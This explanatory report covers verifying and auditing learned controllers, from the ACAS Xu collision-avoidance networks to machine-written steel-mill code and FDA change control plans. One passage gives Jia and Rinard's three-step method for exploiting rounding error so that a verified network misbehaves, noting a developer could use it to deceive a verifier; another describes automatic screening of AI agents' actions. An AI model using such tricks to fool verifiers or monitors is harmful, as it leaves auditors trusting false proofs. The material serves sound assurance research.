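Averages like these can hide disagreements in particular situations. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables entry by entry in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of cases where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where the tables gave a turn. These tables cover about 450 million situations, so they aren't the ones that Julian and colleagues compressed, and part of the mismatch may come from differences between the two versions.

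### Tracing code to requirements

Under DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, developers keep records linking requirements, code and tests. For example, if the system must not advise a turn when the intruder is more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) away, a programmer writes a line that compares the distance with 60,760, records which requirement the line fulfils and adds a test for it.

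An auditor can follow this trail from the requirements to find behaviour that the developer forgot to program, or from the code to find lines that fulfil no requirement and ask why they are there. At Volkswagen, an auditor would have asked which requirement called for comparing a car's distance with the schedule of an official test. The company could have invented one, but it would have had to give an answer. The tests must also exercise all the code, which exposes any part they have missed.

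A neural network passes these checks easily. The code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, which traces to a requirement to evaluate the network, and a single encounter can exercise every line. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight's value can be traced to a requirement, because training adjusted all 13,305 weights together to match the whole table.

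The auditor can still test the network against each requirement, but can no longer trace the program back to the requirements, which is how they would find behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Proving a limit on a small network

Formal verification can replace some of what tracing provides, because a proof covers every input in a range, including inputs no tester would think to try.

The neurons in the ACAS Xu networks differ slightly from the one in the heater. Instead of putting out a 1 when its total is positive, each neuron puts out the total itself, and it puts out zero when the total is negative. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as max(0, total). Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two such neurons and an output y:

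h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method works out the range of each neuron separately. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does h₂. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which isn't enough for the proof. The method overestimates y because h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x is 0.

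Splitting the range of x in the middle and repeating the calculation on each half gives a better answer:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

Neither half exceeds 1.5, so the requirement holds for every x.

A verifier can split on the neurons instead of the input. A neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its total. In this example h₂'s total is never negative, so only h₁ needs two cases. If h₁ is off, y = 1 − x. If it is on, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. Neither formula can exceed 1, so splitting on the neurons proves a tighter limit.

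Each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so n neurons give 2ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Many of these combinations can't occur, and a good verifier avoids examining them one by one. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve it quickly in every case.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

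Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the requirement. It lets the neurons' values be temporarily inconsistent during the search, and delays splitting for as long as it can.

Suppose the program is looking for an x that makes y equal 1.6 in the small network. It might start with x = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.6. These add up to 1.6, but h₂ should be 0 when x is 1. Moving x to 0.4 makes h₂ correct, but now h₁ should be 0. The program keeps making such corrections, and splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. If it rules out every case, it has proved that no such input exists.

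Katz and colleagues tried this on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The times below are for the cases that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
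| 3. No "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. No "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. "Clear" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
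| 8. After "weak left", only "clear" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. "Clear" for a distant intruder | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The results took about ten days of computing, which was good for 2017. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of the general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

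For property 8, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's advice differed from the table's. There had already been signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. But retraining can change every weight in a network, so any earlier proofs about the network would have to be redone.

The researchers decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable and that the property had been too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so if they have just advised a turn, they may give "clear" a poor score even when the intruder is far away.

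### Rounding errors

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds the result of each step. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct proofs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a proof false. They used networks that classify images, along with a verifier that certifies when no small change to a picture can alter its classification. Their method had three steps:

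1. Darken a picture until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered version that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments to that version until rounding errors push the network into a different answer.

The researchers' search produced a picture that the verifier had certified couldn't exist. Different software libraries and processors round differently, so the researchers had to search separately for each one. A proof about a set of weights may therefore not hold when those weights run on another processor, even though their hash would still match.

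Rounding matters most when a proof has little margin. In the small network, y never exceeds 1, so a rounding error is very unlikely to take it past 1.5, but it could easily take it past 1. A margin is reliable only if somebody has worked out how large the errors can get. Jia and Rinard also showed that whoever chooses the weights can exploit rounding to deceive a verifier, which matters to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. They recommend verifiers that account for rounding, or networks that use only whole-number arithmetic.

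### Analysing the network and the aircraft together

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole process under conditions that favoured the system. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

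The researchers rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision, in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these situations into 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see whether the networks' advice would have led to the near collision. They repeated this until they found no earlier position that could have led there or reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet away.

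The search usually found a near collision within a minute, and the near collision still occurred when the researchers replayed the encounter without rounding the inputs. In one case, the drone was slow, the intruder was fast, and the first turn came too late. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction, but they are far apart as network inputs.

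Random testing would have missed many of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same height. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or about one near collision in every 14 batches.

Bak and Tran proved the version with rounded inputs safe when the drone flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, much faster than most drones fly. The proof took 32 minutes. They found another near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. They did not analyse the table in the same way, so it might have caused some of the same near collisions.

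Rounding the inputs also helps auditors. It makes the network equivalent to a large table again, so a verifier can check a network of any size or design just by running it on every possible input.

### Choosing what to prove

A common objection to formal verification is that a proof is only as good as the property it proves and the model of the world it assumes. For example, all 42 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues tested have property 3. This means they never advise "clear" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching fast, but a network with this property can still turn the drone the wrong way.

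Property 3 also covers very little of the input space. It applies only when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, its heading is within a narrow range and both aircraft are flying at close to their maximum speed. Multiplying the fractions of each input's range that it covers gives about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs. The property is still worth proving because these inputs are especially dangerous. Property 7 covers the full range of inputs to its network, but Reluplex couldn't prove or disprove it.

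Boniol and colleagues checked whether the tables themselves have these properties. They converted five ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables. Four of the ten properties (1, 2, 5 and 7) failed on at least one table. The researchers conclude that several properties proved for the networks don't hold for the system the networks approximate.

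Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Properties 5 and 7 failed only on tables for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not tested, and Reluplex never proved property 7. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams leave out, so the two teams can't have checked exactly the same thing. But if a table and a property conflict, a proof can't show which is wrong, so somebody has to decide.

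The objection applies to ordinary software too, since an auditor can trace every line of code to a requirement that is itself mistaken. An advantage of formal verification is that a failed proof often produces a specific encounter that engineers can replay and discuss. They learned from such encounters that property 2 was too strict and that the violation of property 8 was an error in the network.

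How much an unrealistic model matters also depends on the result. Bak and Tran's assumptions were generous to the system, so a collision under them is strong evidence against it. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be much weaker evidence that the system is safe when a drone's sensors are noisy and the intruder turns.

The diagrams also weaken the original case for using networks. All five take about 12 megabytes in total, well within Julian and colleagues' target. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the code generated from the diagrams matches every entry in the tables. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to deal with several intruders at once.

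### Newer verifiers

Several verifiers have since outperformed Reluplex, but researchers still build on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading verifiers, which bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of just a highest and a lowest value.

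In the small network, for example, h₁ is never greater than x, and h₂ is exactly 1 − x. Adding these gives

y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1.

The x's cancel, which proves the tightest possible limit without any splitting. The simple method failed because it did not account for both neurons depending on the same x. The straight lines preserve this dependence.

In larger networks the lines fit less closely and the verifier still has to split the inputs, but it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it reports the result as unknown. It can also handle formulas that combine a network with the equations for how a vehicle moves, so engineers can check a controller and its surroundings together.

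### Certificates

Following every possible flight from beginning to end takes a lot of computation. A certificate can avoid this by reducing safety over time to conditions that a verifier can check one moment at a time.

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop. If it is d metres from the wall, let

B = d − v²/4,

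which is the distance that would be left over if it braked now. At 50 metres and 10 metres per second, B is 50 − 25 = 25.

B is a certificate of safety if it meets three conditions, which are stated in general form in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025). B must be zero or more wherever the cart can start and negative wherever the cart has hit the wall, and the controller must never let B fall below zero. A controller that brakes fully whenever B reaches zero meets the third condition, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate. The cart can therefore never hit the wall.

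If nobody knows a suitable formula for a complicated machine, engineers can train two networks together, one as the controller and one as the certificate. A verifier looks for situations that break the conditions, the engineers add these to the training examples, and the process repeats until the verifier finds none. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls the result a neural proof. The proof holds even if the certificate is as unreadable as the controller. An outsider who has both networks and the model of the machine can repeat the final check without trusting the training or the people who did it.

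Checking the certificate gets much harder as the number of quantities grows. A grid with 100 steps for each of five quantities has ten billion points, while a single path might pass through only a few hundred of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose checking the certificate while the machine is running. Their monitor computes where the machine could go in the next short period and checks only that region. If the check fails, the monitor warns early enough for a backup system to take over. It doesn't need access to the controller, but it has to finish each check before the next observation arrives.

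### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If verification fails, blocking the last action before the accident may not help, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash whatever it does next. Retraining may fix the fault but can cause new ones elsewhere.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for making local repairs to learned controllers that divide all possible situations into cells and take the same action throughout each cell. The method calculates, step by step, which situations the machine could reach. When some of these are unsafe, it looks for different actions that would avoid the danger. If no action at that step would, it goes back one step at a time until it finds one that does. It then combines the repairs into a patch that changes only the cells chosen for repair.

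In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front. This took about 19 seconds when the researchers specified only what counts as a collision, and it changed about 13 percent of the cells. For comparison, the researchers retrained conventional neural networks for another 200,000 steps, but none avoided every collision in tests.

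In another task, a simulated car behaved safely in 1,000 sample runs, but the verifier couldn't certify its controller as safe until ReachECO changed 39 cells. The sample runs had rarely visited some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or it may have been safe but impossible to certify because the verifier overestimates where the car can go.

Such a patch is also much easier to audit than a retrained network, because a reviewer can list each changed cell with its old and new action and confirm that nothing else differs. Kresse and colleagues have tried the method only on fairly simple machines, not on ACAS Xu, and it requires a controller designed as this kind of digital circuit.

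### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics would be unprecedented. Since then, US and European authorities have been working out what evidence they would accept.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems, so a proof about them stays valid until somebody changes the weights or how the aircraft computes with them.

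The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in 2021 and expanded it in 2024. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, test the trained model on separate data and confirm that the installed version behaves the same way. It accepts formal verification as one possible source of evidence. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on turning this approach into official guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. A system that steers a drone without waiting for a pilot might fall outside those categories.

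SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, formed a joint group in 2019 to produce a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. Their standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is intended for models that finish learning before approval.

The general approach is to trace requirements to the training data and to tests of the finished model, instead of to individual weights. For example, a requirement to cope with fast intruders when the drone is slow becomes a requirement to include enough such encounters in the data. This restores part of the traceability, but there is still no way to trace the program back to the requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by specialists in robotics and formal verification, describes assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved.

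ACAS Xu suggests that good data alone won't be enough. Julian and colleagues had the table's score for every advisory at all 120 million points, far more complete data than most projects can collect. Reluplex still found a network whose advice contradicted the table.

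## Learned controllers rewritten as readable code

An auditor can't trace the weights of an ACAS Xu network back to requirements. A computer can instead learn to control a machine and produce rules or code that people can read. Researchers have tried this since at least 1990, drawing the skill from human operators, neural networks and, most recently, language models.

### Rules learned from pilots

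*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes an autopilot that Sammut and three colleagues built in 1992 from recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft. They wanted to capture skills that pilots use without thinking and so can't explain. Three people each flew the same seven-stage route 30 times, from take-off to landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action and the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. This produced about 90,000 records.

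A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. Each stage had four trees, one for each control, so each pilot's autopilot had 28. The team then converted the trees into ordinary if-statements. One pilot's take-off rule for the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, was:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
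- Otherwise, if the aircraft isn't moving, keep the stick level.
- Otherwise, pull back hard.

Anyone can follow this rule, but no one could tell from it that the nose usually rose to 11 degrees. The autopilot delayed every action to imitate the pilot's reaction time, and the delay was in another part of the program.

A reader could also easily miss how the trees worked together. In a left turn, one tree banked the aircraft until its wings tilted by more than 8 degrees. Another pulled the nose up once the tilt exceeded 2 degrees. Neither tree referred to the other, so only someone who knew how the aircraft responded could tell that they produced a coordinated turn. The full rules for this turn were so complex that Sammut printed a heavily simplified version.

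The autopilot flew more smoothly than the pilots but coped badly with disturbances. The pilots had flown in calm air, where a level aircraft needs no correction, so their records contained few examples of how to recover. The trees responded to the aircraft's situation, which GE's record-playback tapes could not do, but neither the trees nor the tapes recorded what the operator was trying to achieve.

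### Extracting a tree from a network

A neural network can also serve as the teacher. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented a method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. A trained network controls the machine while a program records each situation and the network's action.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
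3. The tree takes over. For every situation it gets into, the program records what the network would have done.
4. The program fits a new tree to all the records and repeats the process several times, then keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step is needed because a tree's small mistakes can lead to situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. For the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes (questions and final actions) to 769.

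Other tasks needed trees of very different sizes. A tree with a single question could balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 points compared with the network's 4,189.

A reader can trace one situation through even the largest tree to see which conditions led to the action. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) doesn't count deep trees as interpretable, because people can't work through them themselves. Some trees may be larger than they need to be, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

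Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted decision trees that were easy to verify. They calculated how far the readings in Pong could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds for each of five situations. The verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds to do the same for a neural network in four of the situations, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### When the tree and the network disagree

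Suppose a one-neuron network balances a pole by pushing the cart left or right. Its inputs are the pole's angle in degrees and its speed in degrees per second, both positive towards the right. It pushes right when

3 × angle + speed > 0

and left otherwise. A tree extracted from it might have three questions:

1. Is the angle greater than 1? If so, push right.
2. Is it less than −1? If so, push left.
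3. Otherwise, is the speed greater than 0? Push right if so, and left if not.

| Angle | Speed | Network's total | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | right | right |
| −2 | 1 | −5 | left | left |
| 0 | −4 | −4 | left | left |
| 2 | −9 | −3 | left | right |

In the last row, the pole leans right but is swinging back quickly. The network pushes left to slow the swing before the pole falls over the other way. The tree pushes right, which makes the pole swing faster. If nobody bumped the pole while the program was collecting records, the tree may have had no such case to learn from.

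The fidelity of a readable substitute is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Even 99.9 percent may not be enough, because a controller that makes 50 decisions a second would still differ from the original every 20 seconds on average. The percentage also doesn't show whether those differences matter. Equal scores on a task don't prove fidelity, because two controllers can both keep a pole upright with different pushes.

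An audit of a decision tree extracted from a learned controller covers the machine only if the tree controls it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. A verifier then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a question to the top of the tree and proved that the new version never loses.

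The original network didn't have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others. If they had audited the tree but kept using the network, they would have fixed a fault only the tree had and learned nothing about any faults in the network. An inspector can rule out this mix-up by checking that the installed program's hash matches that of the audited tree.

Even when the tree is installed, its inputs remain unaudited. The 769-node tree for Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software had to extract from the screen image.

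### Nineteen neurons and a camera

This division matters even more in a car that steers by camera. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, kept a neural network as the controller but made it very small, with 19 neurons and 253 connections. It takes 32 inputs and keeps a car in its lane. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, explain that twelve neurons weigh the incoming signals, six are linked in loops that give the controller a memory, and one produces the steering command.

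According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the team could identify the role of every neuron in any driving decision. But a small network isn't always easy to understand. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, warn that if several neurons share responsibility for one behaviour, their individual outputs can be hard to interpret. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron's output to find which conditions it tracked. A retitled version of their paper, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, describes a neuron that responds to the car's lane position and heading, with finer control when the car is right of centre. Such a tree is a readable substitute for the neuron, so it may not match the neuron exactly.

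The 32 inputs come from a separate vision network that processes the camera image. The whole system has 75,000 trainable numbers. In the version that Farsang and colleagues tested, the 19-neuron controller had 1,833, which would be about 2.4 percent of that total. Nearly all the trainable numbers are therefore in the vision network, which has no neuron-by-neuron explanation.

The researchers examined the vision network with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps mostly highlighted the kerb and the horizon. This is reassuring, but the maps don't show how the network turns those parts of the picture into 32 numbers, or whether it would mistake a ridge of snow for a kerb. If it did, the 19 neurons could work exactly as the auditor expected and still steer the car off the road.

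### A language model writes the controller

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used a language model to write controllers in Python for a simulated steel mill. In hot rolling, a mill passes a heated slab between rollers several times to thin it, for example from 100 to 10 millimetres. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It has up to 25 passes to reach the target thickness, and should also get close to the target temperature and crystal grain size.

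In each round of the search, the language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed three strategies in words, picked one and wrote it as a Python function. The simulator ran the function on eight rolling jobs. The model then used a detailed breakdown of the scores to revise the program or try something different.

The researchers ran this search 52 times, totaling 730 rounds and about 27 hours. Half of the searches found their best program by the fourth round. Searches of 10 to 20 rounds made the best use of the budget, because shorter ones left too little time for improvement and longer ones brought diminishing returns. Since nobody knows the right length in advance, the researchers also tried a standard schedule that mixes short and long searches. It took 160 rounds and just over four hours. Its best program scored 51.6 points, compared with 55.5 for the best from the original 52 searches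 and 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

The central part of the best program decides how much to remove:

```
remaining = thickness - target
if remaining <= largest reduction allowed:
    remove all of it
else:
    strain = 0.8 if the grains are over twice the target size
             0.4 if they are otherwise too large
             0.1 if they are small enough
    remove thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
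```

Strain measures how much a pass deforms the steel, and heavier rolling makes the grains finer. A metallurgist can check this reasoning and change any of the numbers. The rest of the program is just as clear. For instance, it waits longer between passes if the steel is more than 25 degrees too hot.

Reading the program also exposes a mistake, a branch that can never run. The branch, which a comment labels as conservative, is meant to split the last reduction into two passes. In every case it was written for, the program has already removed all the remaining thickness, so the comment describes something the program never does.

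The language model is far harder to read than the programs it writes, but nobody needs it once the search is over. The Python function is the controller itself rather than an approximation of one, so fidelity isn't a problem. Siboni and colleagues didn't compare their programs with neural networks, so the study doesn't show whether the readable programs perform worse, or by how much.

### Familiar and unfamiliar jobs

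No single program was best at every job. Simulating a job takes well under a second, so a mill could try several programs on each new job and use the one with the best result. Siboni and colleagues built a portfolio for this purpose by starting with the best program overall and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the results on jobs where those already chosen did poorly.

They tested the programs on 81 jobs similar to those used in the search and on 42 that differed more, with thicker slabs, thinner targets or several changes at once. The table shows the average scores for programs from the search that produced the overall winner.

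| Controller | Familiar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 46.7 | 37.2 | 40 of 42 |
| Best single program | 60.9 | 41.8 | 37 of 42 |
| Portfolio of four | about 65 | 58.7 | 41 of 42 |

One of the best program's failures came when it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres. The slab reached 5.400015 millimetres, leaving 3.400015 to remove. The mill's settings go up in steps of 0.1, so the largest reduction allowed was 3.4. The remaining thickness was greater than this by 0.000015 millimetres, so the program didn't finish the job in that pass. Instead it used the lowest strain:

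5.4 × (1 − exp(−0.1)) ≈ 0.5

The simulator ignores any reduction smaller than 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed the same and the program made the same request on every pass until it had used all 25.

Every line involved in this fault is easy to read, but to find the fault, a reader would have had to consider the program together with two facts about the mill: its 0.1-millimetre steps and its 1-millimetre minimum.

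The portfolio avoids most such failures, but it gives an auditor more to check. The simulator now selects which program runs, so it is part of the control program. If it doesn't match the real mill, it may select an unsuitable program. An identity check should therefore cover the simulator's version as well as the four programs.

### Checking 174 programs

Siboni and colleagues also built an automatic audit and ran it on 174 of the programs. It looks for suspicious code, calculates the possible range of each output and checks 11 rules about how a rolling controller should behave. Where it can, it proves a rule for all valid inputs with Z3, a general-purpose formal verification program. It tests the other rules on 207 inputs, most of them random.

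The audit proved three safety rules for all 174 programs. The programs never roll a slab thinner than its target, never select more than the maximum reduction and never select a negative one. The simulator gives each program a list of permitted reductions that already excludes all three mistakes, so the proofs show only that the programs choose from the list.

The rules also check the commands a program issues but not the force that results. On the 81 familiar jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the handwritten controller. No rule requires progress either, so the program that got stuck passed the audit. Siboni and colleagues suggest a rule that would have caught it, requiring the program to remove at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and a 1-millimetre pass is allowed.

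The audit software also had faults. One of the rules is that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. The software at first reported a proof of this for 63 programs, including the best one, which breaks the rule. With a target of 5 millimetres, the best program removes 2.0 millimetres from a slab 7.00 millimetres thick but only 0.7 millimetres from one 7.05 millimetres thick. The random tests also missed this violation. When the software couldn't translate a piece of code, it had kept using an old value, so its proof applied to a program that always removed nothing. Another proof compared a formula with itself, so it succeeded for every program. The researchers found these faults when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and corrected them.

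### More code than people can read

The searches took about two minutes per round on average, much faster than an engineer could review each new program. The difference in speed hardly matters for a mill that will install four programs, but it matters more for a company that keeps adding machine-written code to the software it relies on.

Anthropic's language model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which cites Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing. The average amount of code added per engineer each day from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. The filing doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the code went into use without human changes.

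Suppose an engineer added 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's code would have taken 15 minutes. At 45 times the volume, it would take over 11 hours, so each engineer would need more than one full-time reviewer. The amount of code makes it hard to review, as with the 15,000 cards for a woven tablecloth.

Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, but Claude also reviews code and automates safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Company figures in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* suggest why Anthropic relies on automatic checks. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Automatic screening made more than a billion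 decisions about their actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. That is over 21,000 blocked actions, or roughly 700 a day, so reading even those would be a lot of work.

One reply is that people don't need to read every line, because computers can check code at any volume. They can run tests, prove properties and check types, for example by confirming that a program never uses text where it needs a number. The steel study supports this, because its audit typically took 0.05 seconds per program and so could check a million similar programs in about 14 hours. Human readers are also unreliable and, for example, missed the Heartbleed bug for two years.

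This reply is strong when somebody has stated the right requirements and the checker works. Both conditions failed at times in the steel study, where a program that got stuck passed every safety rule and faulty software produced proofs of false claims. The study's programs were also unusually easy to check, because they were short functions that could use only two mathematical libraries. Even so, many of the rules had to be checked with random tests instead of Z3. Most company software is larger and interacts with files, networks and other programs.

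Tests are also weaker evidence if the same model writes both the tests and the code. If the model has misunderstood what the code is for, both may contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass. The factory that wove Apollo's core ropes had this problem when it made its weaving and checking tapes from one master.

People with limited reading time can use it better by focusing on the requirements, the checking software, and any changes to either. The 11 rules for the steel mill fit on one page. An engineer who knew the process could have read them and noticed that none required the slab to get thinner. Siboni and colleagues discovered this gap only when their best program got stuck.

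## Medical devices whose learned software changes after approval

A company that sells medical software in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it. By 5 December 2025 the agency had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

FDA reviews the evidence for one version of a device. Manufacturers can often improve learned software by retraining it on data from more patients, but the agency hasn't reviewed the new version. Patients might have to wait for a better version if every retraining needed a new application, but if none did, the authorisation would soon be based on a version no longer in use.

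FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. FDA authorises the plan together with the device.

### Locked, retrained and continually learning models

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) illustrates the idea with hypothetical devices. In one, software reads signals such as blood pressure from an intensive-care monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could manage its model in any of these ways:

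- Locked: the weights stay as they were when FDA authorised the device, so the same signals always produce the same answer.
- Retrained in versions: the company trains the model on new data, tests it and releases it as version 2. Each version stays locked until the next one replaces it.
- Continually learning: the software adjusts its own weights during use, perhaps differently in each hospital.

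An inspector can identify a locked model or a numbered release by its hash. A continually learning model would fail that check after its first adjustment, even if it was working as intended. The inspector would have to examine the procedure that changes the weights, and would need saved copies to find out which weights were in use on a particular day.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit the extent of these updates and discuss them with the agency early.

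### What the plan contains

*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Congress explicitly authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2022, although FDA had already accepted some. Under the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak device authorised by promising to improve it later.

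FDA's guidance on what to put in a plan is not binding. FDA reissued it in August 2025 under the same title, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that it still includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
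2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that each change must achieve. If a change can't meet them, the company must record the failure and not release the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the company makes all of them.

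The FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to the methods for making and testing it. The table resembles the tracing that aviation authorities expect, except that it links each change to its tests rather than to particular weights in the model.

### Changes that need a new submission

A plan can't normally change what a device is for. The table shows how FDA applies this to some of its hypothetical devices.

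| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with little or no loss of sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones, if their cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
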